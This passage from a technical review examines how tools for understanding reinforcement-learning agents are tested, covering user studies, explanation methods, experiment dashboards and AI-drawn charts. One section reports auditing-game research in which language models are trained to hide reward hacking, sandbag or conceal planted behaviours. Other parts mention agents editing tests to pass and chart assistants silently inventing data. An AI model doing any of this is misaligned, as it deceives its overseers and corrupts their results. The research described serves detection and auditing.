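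Two published studies contain parts of this test. Kompatscher and colleagues judged their two interfaces partly by the agents that people trained with them, but the participants chose between clips and did not diagnose a fault or propose a change to the training. The Vizarel walkthrough by Deshpande and colleagues includes a diagnosis and a proposed change, but the tool's makers wrote it and it has no comparison group. Neither study shows that a tool leads researchers to better changes than they would have made without it.

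Mackay and Beaudouin-Lafon's objection to controlled studies is weaker here. They were considering an abstract concept that might influence a design in many ways, whereas the retraining test involves one piece of software and one outcome. Random assignment also spreads other differences between people across both groups.

### Asking an assistant for a view

Building a new view used to be mostly programming. A researcher can now describe a chart to an AI coding assistant and have it in a minute or two. By Beaudouin-Lafon's definition, the chart alone doesn't demonstrate generative power, because a person must have arrived at an idea they would otherwise have missed.

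Assistants make the first building task much easier to pass, because users can now create new charts with almost any tool that exports its data. A fair comparison therefore gives the control group the same assistant and the raw logs. If that group builds equally good views, the tool has added no generative power in this sense. It may still help by recording data that nobody would have thought to save, or by linking a point on a curve to the state behind it. Shared objects also become more valuable, because ten researchers who each ask an assistant for a success-rate chart may otherwise end up with ten scripts and several definitions of "collected the coin".

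The charts are also not reliable enough to use unchecked. In *Raiven*, Irger, Hugie and colleagues (2026) gave 100 requests for visualisations to three general models, ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors. Each model had one attempt at each request. People scored the results from 0 to 1, checking whether each view appeared, had the right chart type and variables, and used the real data, and whether any links between views worked.

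| | ChatGPT 5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary charts that ran | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Average score for ordinary charts | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Scientific images that ran | 67% | 51% | 61% |
| Average score for scientific images | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Invented or substituted data, all requests | 2% | 4% | 2% |

The scientific images include three-dimensional pictures of medical scans. Return curves and histograms of actions are ordinary charts, so the higher scores are the better guide for most work on agents. The invented data is still a serious problem, because at these rates a researcher who requests 50 charts during a project would get one or two based on false data.

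Irger and colleagues' system, Raiven, reduces this risk by keeping the data from the language model. The model receives only information such as variable names and types, and writes a short specification in a restricted language. An ordinary program then checks the specification and draws the chart. In the benchmark, every Raiven result ran, none contained invented data, and the average score was 0.99.

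That comparison favours Raiven in some ways. The requests covered what Raiven's language can express, the general models had no chance to correct their mistakes, and three of the paper's authors did the grading, though their scores closely matched each other and those of a separate AI model. For ordinary charts, Raiven scored only slightly higher than the best general model, at 0.99 to 0.97.

A chart can also be wrong when all its data is real. Raiven put time labels in alphabetical order, so t10 came before t2. The same mistake with checkpoints would put step 10,000 before step 2,000, and the curve could show a collapse and recovery that never happened. Raiven also plots missing values and zeros as they appear in the data, without warning that a run may have crashed.

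Irger and colleagues then asked seven visualisation researchers to rebuild three dashboards from printed pictures. Each researcher did all three tasks both with Raiven and with AI assistants of their choice. On the task with a medical scan, several assistants failed to read the file and substituted made-up data without warning. One participant spent more than 20 minutes before noticing, and another received an artificial skull. The participants were specialists, and the scan had a familiar shape. An invented return curve would be harder to spot, because real ones are noisy and people have little idea what a particular one should look like.

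Participants rated Raiven significantly better for efficiency and for ease of making correct visualisations. But they could see the finished dashboard from the start, so the study measured how well they could reproduce a view, not whether they could think of a useful one. Some of these experts also had difficulty describing a view in words. Several used the wrong term, such as "bar chart" for a histogram, and both Raiven and the other assistants interpreted those terms literally.

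### Checking the assistant's work

Asking the assistant to look at its own chart is a weak check. In *Beyond Pixels*, Lu, Shin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 rebuild 500 charts from pictures and answer 6,706 yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether two lines cross. Its best accuracy was 81%, compared with 50% for guessing, when it could read the numbers behind its rebuilt charts and also zoom in or hide lines. Changing the view helped most where shapes overlapped, as learning curves usually do.

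The 81% doesn't apply directly to a dashboard. The model estimated the numbers behind the rebuilt chart from the picture, so it could read a number exactly and still be wrong. An assistant that made the chart itself could read the actual plotted values, but those values only show what the chart contains. They would match the chart even if the assistant had invented or heavily smoothed the data.

So the user has to go back to the original log. A few checks catch most of the errors described here:

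- Rename the data file and run the code again. Code that reads the file should stop with an error. If the chart still appears, its numbers come from an old copy or from nowhere.
- Count the runs, episodes and steps in the chart and compare them with the log. Crashed runs are easy to lose and may be the most important ones.
- Recalculate a few points by hand, and check the order of the checkpoints, the smoothing and the discount.
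- Run the code on a small made-up log with a known answer, such as ten episodes in which the agent collects the coin exactly four times.

These checks now take longer than making the chart. In the benchmark by Irger and colleagues, the general models took between 48 seconds and two minutes per visualisation on average and cost 10 to 28 cents. A scorer who times the building tasks should therefore measure until the user has verified the view, not just until it first appears.

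Assistants can suggest changes to training and also draw charts, so both groups in the retraining test should have the same assistant. The experimenter should also retrain agents with changes that the assistant proposes from the raw logs alone. If those changes work as often as the ones proposed by people with the tool, the tool and its users have not improved on what the assistant can do alone.

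## Testing a tool on people who have to find something out

The retraining test takes a lot of computing. A test that takes less checks only the diagnosis. The experimenter gives people a tool and an unfamiliar agent, asks them a question with a known answer, and counts how many get it right.

Researchers seldom test these tools on people at all. According to Towers and colleagues, Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 16 of the 74 papers they reviewed on explaining reinforcement-learning agents. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which covers papers up to 2024, found them in 55 of 238. A 2022 preprint with the same title found them in 12 of 49. All three shares are between 21% and 25%, but they aren't independent, because the largest survey took some of its papers from the one by Milani and colleagues. Each count also covers many years, so it could hide a recent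 rise.

These counts include studies that only asked people for their opinion of an explanation, so fewer studies must have checked whether anyone learned the truth from one.

### What to ask people

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an explanation should be judged by its actionability, which they define as its ability to affect or change what people do. Ratings of confidence or understanding record opinions instead, and can depend on the wording of the question and on who answers it. For people who debug agents, Gyevnar and Towers propose five measures of behaviour:

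| Measure | What the participant does | Strengths | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predicts the agent's next action or next few actions | Easy to check, and works in any environment | Impractical with very many possible actions; sometimes easy to guess; reveals little about long tasks |
| Goal | Picks the agent's overall goal from a list | Easy to measure, and copes with changes to the environment | Requires several reward functions, each with a description and a trained agent |
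| Sub-goal | Predicts what the agent will try to achieve next | Reveals more about long tasks | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
| Counterfactual | Identifies a change to the state that would alter the agent's action | Easy to check, and works in any environment | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computing |
| Time | Answers one of the other questions while a hidden timer runs | Easy to measure | Very noisy |

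Suppose an agent in the coin game presses "right" on 18 of every 20 steps. Someone who always answers "right" will predict 90% of its actions without understanding the agent. Gyevnar and Towers therefore recommend including a "no explanation" condition to measure how well people do by guessing. They add that this condition could include a plain description of the agent's next action.

The goal question looks like a better way to tell the coin-seeker from the right-goer, but the experimenter has to confirm each agent's goal by watching what it does on altered levels. Gyevnar and Towers instead take the right answer from the reward function used in training. Both agents trained on the same reward, so under this method the right answer would be "collect the coin" for both, and a participant who noticed that one of them just runs right would be marked wrong.

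Sub-goals are even harder to score. If the coin-seeker is walking towards a ladder below the coin, its sub-goal could be the ladder, the ledge or the coin. Gyevnar and Towers expect that researchers may have to label such states by hand.

Counterfactual questions are often the most useful for debugging because researchers want to know things like whether the agent would climb up if the coin were on the ledge. The experimenter can offer a fixed list of changes and run the agent with each one instead of searching for the smallest change.

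The choice of question also limits what an explanation may contain, because the explanation can't give away the answer. It can't state the agent's next action if people have to predict that action, or describe the agent's goal if they have to identify it.

### Four explanations of a Ms. Pac-Man agent

Towers and colleagues used the goal question to compare four explanation methods. They trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, an Atari game in which the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. Each agent had one of four reward functions:

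- 1 point for each dot eaten;
- 1 point for each energy pill, and for each ghost eaten while a pill makes the ghosts vulnerable;
- 0.5 points for every step survived;
- a penalty of 0.5 points for every step survived, which rewards losing a life quickly.

They included the last goal because people who debug agents also have to recognise behaviour that makes no sense to a human player.

The 100 participants, recruited online, answered four questions for each method. Each question showed a moment from a game with an explanation of the agent's decision. The participant chose one of the four goals and rated their confidence. After each method, they rated how well the explanation had helped them understand the goal.

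| Method | What participants saw | Correct answers | People with 3 or 4 right out of 4 | Confident answers that were wrong | Rated understanding, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training video | The agent playing on from a similar moment in its training | 53.0% | 44 | 43% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | Text and a chart of the rewards the agent expects over 40 steps | 34.9% | 9 | 63% | 3.01 |
| Action description | A sentence about the agent's next action | 28.7% | 8 | 72% | 3.50 |
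| Heat map | An image marking what most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 5 | 76% | 3.23 |

The column for confident answers combines "confident" and "very confident", using the published counts.

Someone who guesses among four goals has a 25% chance of being right each time. The chance of getting at least three right out of four is

$$4 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^3 \times \tfrac{3}{4} + \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^4 = \tfrac{13}{256} \approx 5.1\%$$

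About 5 of 100 people who guessed would therefore get at least three of the four answers right, and 5 people did so with the heat map. The results for the action description (8 people) and the reward forecast (9) aren't strong evidence of understanding either, because 100 guessers would produce 9 or more about 7% of the time. With the training video, 44 people did so, far more than guessing would produce, although more than half of the participants still got at least two answers wrong.

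The averages also hide differences between goals. With the reward forecast, participants were right 50.5% of the time about the agent that tried to lose a life, but close to chance about the other three. The agent that tried to lose a life was the only one with negative rewards, so participants could identify it from a minus sign.

With the action description, participants were most accurate on the survival goal, at 46.5%. But they answered "survive" 144 times out of 400, and anyone who chose it that often regardless of the explanation would get 36% of the survival questions right. Experimenters should therefore publish which answers people gave for each goal, as Towers and colleagues did, not just the share that was correct.

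People shown the heat map did slightly worse than guessing, and their most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen that people think matter for a goal differ from the parts that matter to the network. The map came from SARFA, which kept the game score out of its maps in tests by Huber and colleagues, so doing well on an accuracy check doesn't make a map useful to people. But SARFA explains only the next action, and people might do better with it on a question about that action.

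The training video is the explanation most like watching the agent. It clearly beat the action description, which is close to the "no explanation" condition that Gyevnar and Towers suggest. But no group watched ordinary rollouts, which researchers can record without an explanation method, so the study doesn't show that choosing a similar moment from training helps more than ordinary rollouts would.

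People's ratings were a poor guide to what they had learned. They rated their understanding almost equally for the training video and the action description, although their accuracy differed by 24 percentage points. They gave the reward forecast the lowest ratings, although it came second in accuracy. A developer who relied on the ratings would have picked the best tool, but would have ranked the action description second and wouldn't have known that people who used it did little better than guessing.

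Participants' confidence predicted their accuracy with only one method, the training video, where 31% of "unconfident" answers and 60% of "very confident" ones were right. With the action description, only 21% of "very confident" answers were right.

These results may not apply to researchers. The reward forecast was the most technical of the four, and someone who trains agents might read it easily. Participants' backgrounds, including their knowledge of AI and of the game, explained about 22% of the variation in accuracy. Towers and colleagues interpret this to mean that background doesn't usefully predict accuracy, but the participants were a general online sample, so the study can't show how specialists would do.

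Four questions per method are also too few to judge any one person. Someone who can identify the goal 70% of the time would get at least three out of four right in only 65% of attempts. With ten questions and a pass mark of six, that person would pass 85% of the time and a guesser only 2%. Towers and colleagues say if they repeated the study, they would consider asking more questions about fewer methods and would add checks that participants were paying attention.

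### Opinions and small studies

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) reports two studies in which ratings and correct answers showed different patterns. The agents are robots in teams that share tasks such as rescuing victims and putting out fires. Each robot has its own policy and sees only nearby squares, so the order of the tasks can vary.

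One study compared two summaries of what a team of robots does. The new summary showed which robots did each task and which tasks had to come before others. The baseline had a separate flowchart for each robot, so people had to work out how the robots cooperated. Each of the 20 participants used both, in an order that varied between participants, and answered questions such as whether one task always had to come before another. On average, they got 4.25 out of 6 right with the new summary and 3.1 with the flowcharts.

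The ratings hardly differed, even though participants gave them after learning their scores. Participants rated the new summary significantly higher only for completeness, out of seven qualities that included understanding, satisfaction and trustworthiness. That difference could be luck, because seven independent tests at the 5% level have about a 30% chance of producing at least one false positive. Boggess and colleagues think people may have liked the flowcharts because the layout was familiar.

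The other study, with 21 people, tested answers to questions such as "When do robots 2 and 4 do task C?" Accuracy improved significantly for all three types of question, and so did all seven ratings. Ratings can therefore agree with performance, but an experimenter can only tell whether they do by measuring both.

The baseline in the study of answers left out conditions that might or might not be necessary, while the new method listed them with the word "may". Participants who saw the baseline therefore lacked information they could have used. The result shows that the extra information helps, but it is weaker evidence about whether the new method presents it well. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), also measured performance separately from ratings. Its 116 participants earned bonuses for correct answers.

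Ratings are still useful. Gyevnar and Towers defend them as a complement to measures of behaviour, because people's opinion of a tool affects whether they adopt it. A tool that doubles the number of correct diagnoses in an experiment won't help researchers who dislike it so much that they go back to their old plots. Experimenters can also use ratings to find strong but false beliefs, if they know which answers were right. Written comments can explain a bad result. Several participants told Towers and colleagues that the survey or the explanations had confused them, so some of the wrong answers may be due to poor instructions.

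A similar argument supports small studies with experts. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes evaluations with people who do the real task from those with lay people, who are much easier to recruit. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) had only 14 participants, but seven developed reinforcement-learning models and the other seven used them. An expert can notice that a plot lacks the one quantity needed to find a fault, an omission a crowd worker would probably miss.

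Seven experts are enough to find problems with a tool. If a feature confuses 30% of researchers, there is a 92% chance that it will confuse at least one of the seven. But that is too few people to measure how well the tool works. If five of the seven find the fault in an agent, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 96%.

### Planted behaviours in language models

Researchers who study language models have developed a harder test, called an auditing game. The experimenter trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended, and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and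 colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate from 19% to 99%, and the teams can't play the same game again once they know the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately do badly on tests, had the same problem. It had ten models but only one team of investigators, so it couldn't estimate how often each detection method works. It recommends using such games to discover how methods fail rather than to guarantee that they succeed.

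Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with an AI investigator, which they could run as often as they liked. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods, which made 56 models in total. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined every model 16 times with each tool. It finished each run with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

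The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a helper model to write many varied openings, had the target model continue them as plain text outside the chat format, and gave the investigator all the results. When the investigator had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

Tools that read or alter a model's internal signals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points for models given the stronger training. A tool meant to push the model towards honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

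Some tools that produced good evidence when tested alone didn't help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it:

- The investigator often didn't use the tool. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue plain text, it never did so.
- The output could distract it. After reading summaries of conversations recorded by Petri, an automated auditing program, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did without them. Half of these runs spent their questions on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation.
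- It couldn't always turn evidence into the right idea. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only fitted the tests. A tool showed signals related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator went on asking general questions about puzzles and code.

A researcher using a dashboard might never open the useful view, might investigate a striking but irrelevant cluster, or might see that the critic assigns a high value to the end wall but not think to move the coin.

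The scoring was generous, since an investigator could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the test doesn't measure how often a tool would lead someone to report a problem in a model that had none. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model by current standards. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as investigators improve.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used much stronger models and behaviours that nobody had planted. In one example, the language model Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 answers, so the names had caused most of the errors.

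Karvonen and colleagues turned many such experiments into counterfactual questions. An AI predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and judged whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The right answer was "yes" if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it changed it by at most 15. The predictor could also consult one of three tools that read the model's internal signals. All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games.

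None of the three tools improved the predictions, and the result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors. The tools' output did change the predictor's answers, but it made some right and others wrong, and the effects cancelled out. The output usually included mentions of both the feature being edited and the behaviour, but seldom an explicit statement that one caused the other. For one tool, such a statement appeared for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

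The tools could still be useful. The predictor already had a hypothesis to judge, but an investigator in an auditing game has to think of one, and a list of related signals may help more with that. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded tools that change the model's signals, because using them could come close to running the experiment itself. In practice, anyone with access to the model would make the edit and observe the result.

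The contrast with earlier games still suggests that planted behaviours can make a tool look better than it is. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that this kind of narrow training changes only a small and readable part of a model, which may make the behaviour easier to find than one that arose on its own. The same could be true of a game-playing agent with a deliberately added fault.

### A protocol for testing diagnosis

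The following design tests whether a tool helps researchers find out what is wrong with an agent. The participants should be people who train agents but have not worked on the tool. Each person first gets an hour of instruction and a practice agent with a known fault.

Someone other than the tool's makers prepares ten agents, eight with a fault and two without. The faults should be of different kinds, such as a reward component with the wrong sign, exploration that stops too early, or training levels that never separate two goals. At least two should come from real projects. To confirm each fault, the experimenter removes the suspected cause, retrains with several seeds, and checks that the behaviour changes.

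Every participant diagnoses ten different agents, five with the tool and five with the baseline. One agent in each set of five has no fault. Half of the participants start with the tool. The experimenter also varies which agents go with the tool, because otherwise the tool or the baseline could do better just by getting the easier agents.

The baseline is a general dashboard that has the same recorded data and checkpoints as the tool being tested and lets participants run rollouts on any level. If participants may use an AI assistant, they have the same one throughout. A baseline with less data would repeat the weakness in the study of the robots' answers.

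Participants get 20 minutes per agent. They write down one diagnosis, or "no fault", and their confidence in it as a percentage. The question is open because a list of options would show people the correct diagnosis, which the AI investigator often failed to think of, though open answers are harder to score. Participants then predict what the agent will do in five altered situations, and the experimenter runs the agent to check. Someone who has guessed the name of a fault without understanding it should do badly on these predictions.

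Two graders, who don't know which tool each participant used, compare each diagnosis with an answer key written in advance. They score diagnoses of faulty agents separately from diagnoses of sound ones. The software also logs which views each participant opened. If the tool makes no difference, the log will show whether participants used it and still failed or never used it.

Suppose people find the fault 40% of the time with the baseline and 60% with the tool. If each person diagnosed a single agent, the study would need about 97 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each person instead diagnosed four faulty agents with the baseline and four with the tool, and the analysis compared each person's two scores, about 30 people in total would be enough. This assumes that the benefit varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

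Testing thirty people at 20 minutes per agent takes 100 hours of specialists' time, not counting the instruction. With 12 people, the chance of detecting the same difference falls to about 40%, so a negative result would mean little. A team that can recruit only 12 should report what went wrong for each of them and not claim to have measured the tool's effect. Recruiting more people doesn't make up for a narrow choice of faults, because the result still comes from eight faulty agents, and a different tool might do better on another eight.

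The experimenter reports both accuracy and confidence for each tool. Suppose people with the baseline are right 40% of the time and 45% confident on average, while people with the tool are right 60% of the time and 90% confident. The tool improves their diagnoses but widens the gap between confidence and accuracy from 5 percentage points to 30. The wider gap matters a great deal unless researchers test every diagnosis by changing the level and running the agent again, a step they may skip if they are confident.

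## How general experiment dashboards score

The baseline in that protocol is a general dashboard because many people who train models already use one. Three of the best known are TensorBoard, from Google's TensorFlow project; Weights & Biases (W&B), a commercial service; and MLflow, an open-source program that Databricks started. All three store a run's settings and files as well as the numbers they plot.

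In 2026, these dashboards have plenty of functions for comparing runs and building charts, but they show little of what an agent did unless the user arranged for it before training. This is nearly the opposite of what Deshpande and colleagues found in 2020, when they wrote that existing tools mostly described agents and did little to help users evaluate or create.

### What the user has to log

W&B's tutorial *Observability tools for reinforcement learning* uses the example of an agent that learns to cross a frozen lake of 16 squares without falling into a hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and the program logs the total for each episode. The curve shows how often the agent succeeds. But a failed episode scores 0 whether the agent fell into a hole or wandered until time ran out, and these failures need different fixes. The user could log the reason with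 one more line of code, but would have to add it before the run.

The program also stores its settings, including a decay rate of 0.995 for random exploration. These settings record what the programmer intended. W&B would still display 0.995 if the programmer forgot to write the code that takes random actions, as in one of the faults that Nikanjam and colleagues collected.

All three dashboards can also hold images and video clips, and W&B has tables in which a row can combine a state, an action and a picture. These functions could show much more of an agent's behaviour than a curve does. They all depend on what the training program sent, though some omissions are easier to repair than others:

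| What the user wants to see | What the program has to log | If it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Return curve | The return of every episode | The curve is lost, unless the program saved the rewards elsewhere |
| Average over seeds | A group name, or every setting of each run | The user can add groups later |
| Plot of settings against scores | The settings and the final score | The user can add settings later from another record |
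| Video of the agent | Clips, or checkpoints | Without a checkpoint, nothing can be done |
| Distance from the coin | Both positions at every step | New rollouts from a checkpoint can supply it, but not for past training episodes |

Regular checkpoints are therefore the most useful thing to save for someone who doesn't yet know what to ask. They take up storage and don't preserve the episodes the agent learned from, but they let the user run an old version of the agent on a level where the coin has moved, although the dashboard won't create that level.

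### How the line is drawn

A run of 50,000 episodes has more points than a chart can usefully display, so W&B reduces them using one of two methods described in its *Point aggregation*. In "full fidelity" mode, W&B divides the horizontal axis into intervals and draws the line through the last value in each. It also calculates each interval's lowest and highest values, but the chart shows them only if the user turns on shading.

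If each interval covers 100 episodes, and the agent earns nothing for 60 of them but recovers before the interval ends, the line shows no collapse. Zooming in would reveal the collapse by making the intervals smaller, but the user has no reason to zoom in on a smooth line.

The other method samples 1,500 points at random. With 50,000 episodes, each has a 3% chance of appearing, so there is a 74% chance that a collapse lasting ten episodes is missing from the chart entirely. The sample isn't fixed, so the collapse may appear on one viewing and not on the next.

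W&B's documentation is inconsistent about the default method. "Point aggregation" lists full fidelity, while the *Line plot reference* lists random sampling. The *Line plot reference* also describes a default vertical range that starts at zero or the smallest positive value. Taken literally, this would leave negative returns off the chart, and many control tasks produce only negative returns. The wording may just be careless, but a user with such a task should check the axis.

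These faults are in the charts, not in the logged data. Users can download every logged value through W&B's API, so anyone who doubts a curve can redraw it from the full history.

### Comparing runs

To compare two training methods with eight seeds each, the user first has to group each method's runs. W&B can group runs that share a value in a chosen column, which is easy with two or three settings. In *Average multiple runs over one parameter*, the W&B user parisi complained that averaging over seeds in a search that varied many settings meant adding every setting except the seed to the grouping by hand. It is simpler to give runs that differ only in seed the same group name, either in the training program or afterwards in the browser, as W&B's *Organize runs* explains. W&B doesn't support grouping by tags, the labels that users attach to runs.

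For each group, W&B can draw the mean, median, minimum or maximum. The choice changes which method leads in the earlier example of methods A and B, where one of A's eight runs scored 440. The mean, which is the default, puts A ahead by 140 to 120, but the median puts B ahead by 120 to 100. W&B doesn't list the interquartile mean or a bootstrap interval among its options.

The shaded band can show the full range, the standard deviation or the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of values. For method A, the standard error is about 40, so a standard-error band goes from 100 to 180. Readers may mistake this for a 95% interval, but the bootstrap interval for the same runs was wider, from 92 to 228.

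In W&B's formula, $n$ is the number of values in an interval of the chart, not the number of runs, but it is also unclear what W&B counts as a value. If an interval held 20 points from each of eight runs and W&B counted all 160, A's band would shrink to 131–149, as though the researcher had trained 160 agents. A user can find out by logging eight artificial runs, each a flat line at one of A's scores, and measuring the band.

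Another default limits W&B charts to the first 10 runs or groups in the list, and the sort order determines which ones come first. Someone who has trained 40 agents and sorted them by final return will see only the best 10. Raising the limit or grouping the runs fixes this.

Some researchers do the statistics outside the dashboard. The library documented in swizz's *Logging* downloads runs from W&B, combines them by seed, and returns the mean, the standard deviation and the number of seeds. This division of labour is sensible, and it gives the user a script to rerun when more seeds finish.

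All three dashboards help users choose settings with a parallel coordinates chart, which has one vertical axis for each setting or score and one line for each run. Users can follow the lines that end at high scores to see which settings those runs share. TensorFlow's *Hyperparameter Tuning with the HParams Dashboard* presents TensorBoard's version as a way to find the most promising settings, and W&B's *Parallel coordinates* and Databricks' *Visualize runs* describe similar charts.

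Such a chart is useful for finding promising settings but unreliable for choosing the best one. Suppose a researcher tries 50 settings with one seed each, and none of them makes any difference. If scores across seeds have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of the 50 will score about 122 on average. The researcher has to retrain the apparent winner with new seeds to find out whether the extra 22 points were luck.

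None of these functions distinguishes the coin-seeker from the right-goer, because the logged numbers are the same for both agents. The dashboard will show the difference clearly if the user also logs each agent's success on levels where the coin has been moved, but the user has to think of that test and run it first.

### Building new charts

W&B does well on the first building task, adding a data stream. Its charts accept formulas, so a user who has logged the horizontal positions of the character and the coin can plot the distance between them without changing the training program. For more elaborate charts, W&B's *Custom charts* describes how to select logged data with a query and draw it with Vega, a language for specifying charts. The user can save the design and call it from other training programs. If expected data doesn't appear, the selected runs may never have logged it, according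 to the same page. TensorBoard accepts plug-ins, and MLflow users can add charts from a menu.

Combining views is harder. A filter in TensorBoard's HParams dashboard applies to all the views at once, according to TensorFlow for R's *Hyperparameter Tuning with the HParams Dashboard*. The second building task requires this kind of link, but the filter selects runs. A researcher studying an agent wants to select moments, such as every step at which the coin lies on a ledge, and see the critic's estimates for them. In a general dashboard, the user would have to log those moments as rows of a table and build the connection.

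A general experiment dashboard still works when the environment changes, because it treats any measurement, such as the distance from a coin or from a box, as a column of numbers.

Charts shared through a hosted dashboard can be lost when the service closes. Neptune (2025), another hosted dashboard, announced in December 2025 that OpenAI was buying it and that it would turn off its hosted service on March 5, 2026. Users had three months to export their data before Neptune deleted it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025) reports that OpenAI had used Neptune for more than a year to compare versions of its models and planned to keep the tools for itself. This suggests that OpenAI's researchers found the dashboard useful, but it doesn't show how much it helped them. Other teams should keep their raw logs and chart definitions somewhere they control, so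 that they don't lose them if a service shuts down.

The other half of generative power is finding a better way to train the agent. Dashboards help when the improvement comes from a setting that somebody has already varied. A learning rate that works will stand out in a parallel coordinates chart, but the chart won't have an axis for the coin's position unless the researcher suspected it mattered.

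### Monitoring and analysis

Bouchoucha and colleagues, who built RLExplorer, argued in 2024 that tools such as TensorBoard and W&B help developers monitor training but can't analyse an agent's behaviour or provide meaningful insights.

W&B's reinforcement-learning tutorial makes a similar distinction between monitoring, which shows that the reward fell by 20%, and observability, which helps the user find out why, for instance because one particular state leads to failure. The tutorial presents W&B as a tool for observability, but its training example logs only the reward of each episode, so a user could notice the fall without being able to identify the state that caused it.

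A determined user could find what failed episodes have in common with the help of a general experiment dashboard, but the dashboard wouldn't supply the analysis. The training program would have to log a table with the states and actions of each episode, which the user could then filter for failures and search for patterns. The dashboard treats a state as one more column and has no built-in checks for how an agent should act. Someone has to decide that, say, a sharp fall in the variety of actions is suspicious, then write the code that measures it.

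Bouchoucha and colleagues also point out that RLExplorer plots quantities that conventional dashboards don't, such as the agent's uncertainty due to lack of experience. TensorBoard could plot this uncertainty too if the training program calculated it. RLExplorer does the calculation itself, which matters most to beginners because they are the least likely to know which quantity they need.

### Evidence from users

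The best independent evidence on whether such tools help is *Machine learning experiment management tools* (Idowu, Osman and colleagues, 2024), which reports a survey of 81 practitioners and an experiment with 15 software-engineering students. In the survey, 69% of those with experience of machine-learning experiments used a specialised tool, and those users averaged 2.7 tools each. 76% agreed that the tools made their experiments more efficient, but only 48% agreed that the tools improved their models.

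The experiment took each student about six hours. The students trained models to predict a number from a table of data, trying different algorithms, inputs and settings, and then answered ten factual questions about their runs. Each student did this three times with different data: once with Neptune's dashboard, once with DVC, a command-line tool, and once with their own methods, such as notes on paper. The order varied between three groups of five.

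With Neptune, the students answered 98% of the questions and got 7% of those answers wrong. With DVC, they answered 96% and got 29% wrong. Without a tool, using their own methods, they answered 84% and got 48% wrong. Out of every 100 questions, they therefore got roughly 91 right with Neptune, 68 with DVC and 44 without a tool. Neptune's error rate was significantly lower than the other two, which didn't differ significantly from each other.

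The comparison between Neptune and DVC is more interesting because both tools record the runs. It suggests that how a tool presents its records affects how well people read them, although the products also differ in other ways. The comparison with no tool partly measures how carefully students take notes. A researcher whose script writes each run's settings and score to a spreadsheet would probably do much better than the students did.

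The students' opinions only partly matched their results. Most of them (73%) thought DVC was easier to learn than Neptune, though the students made about four times as many errors with it. The same share preferred Neptune for looking up past runs.

Idowu and colleagues had every student use all three methods to remove differences between individuals, but then used a test meant for separate groups, which doesn't account for the link between each student's three results. The gap between 7% and 48% is so large that a better test probably wouldn't change the conclusion.

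A bigger problem for judging agent tools is that the students looked up facts, such as how models from earlier runs had performed, and none of them trained an agent or looked for a fault. Idowu and colleagues say their experiment didn't cover debugging. The result supports the claim that a dashboard helps people find what they logged, but doesn't show that it helps them understand an agent better.

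### Viewers for transcripts

Another kind of general tool is designed for reading the transcripts of language-model agents. Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute for testing language models, includes a viewer for the results. The user can open any attempt at a task, read the model's messages and tool calls in order, see the score, and filter the attempts by score. The viewer is strong on description because a researcher can go from a low average to the attempts that failed and read what happened in each.

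But reading transcripts becomes impractical as the number of attempts grows, since a thousand attempts of 50 steps each make 50,000 steps. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, uses language models to do much of the reading. The user describes a behaviour in ordinary words, such as "the agent edits the tests instead of fixing the program", and Docent searches for matching attempts and groups the results into clusters. The user can then compare how often the behaviour appears in two sets of transcripts, such as those from two checkpoints.

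The search results are a model's judgements, so they can miss real cases and include false ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts involve cheating, and the search catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It returns 18 real cases and 49 false ones, so only 27% of what it flags is cheating. The user can find this out by reading the 67 flagged attempts, which takes an hour or two.

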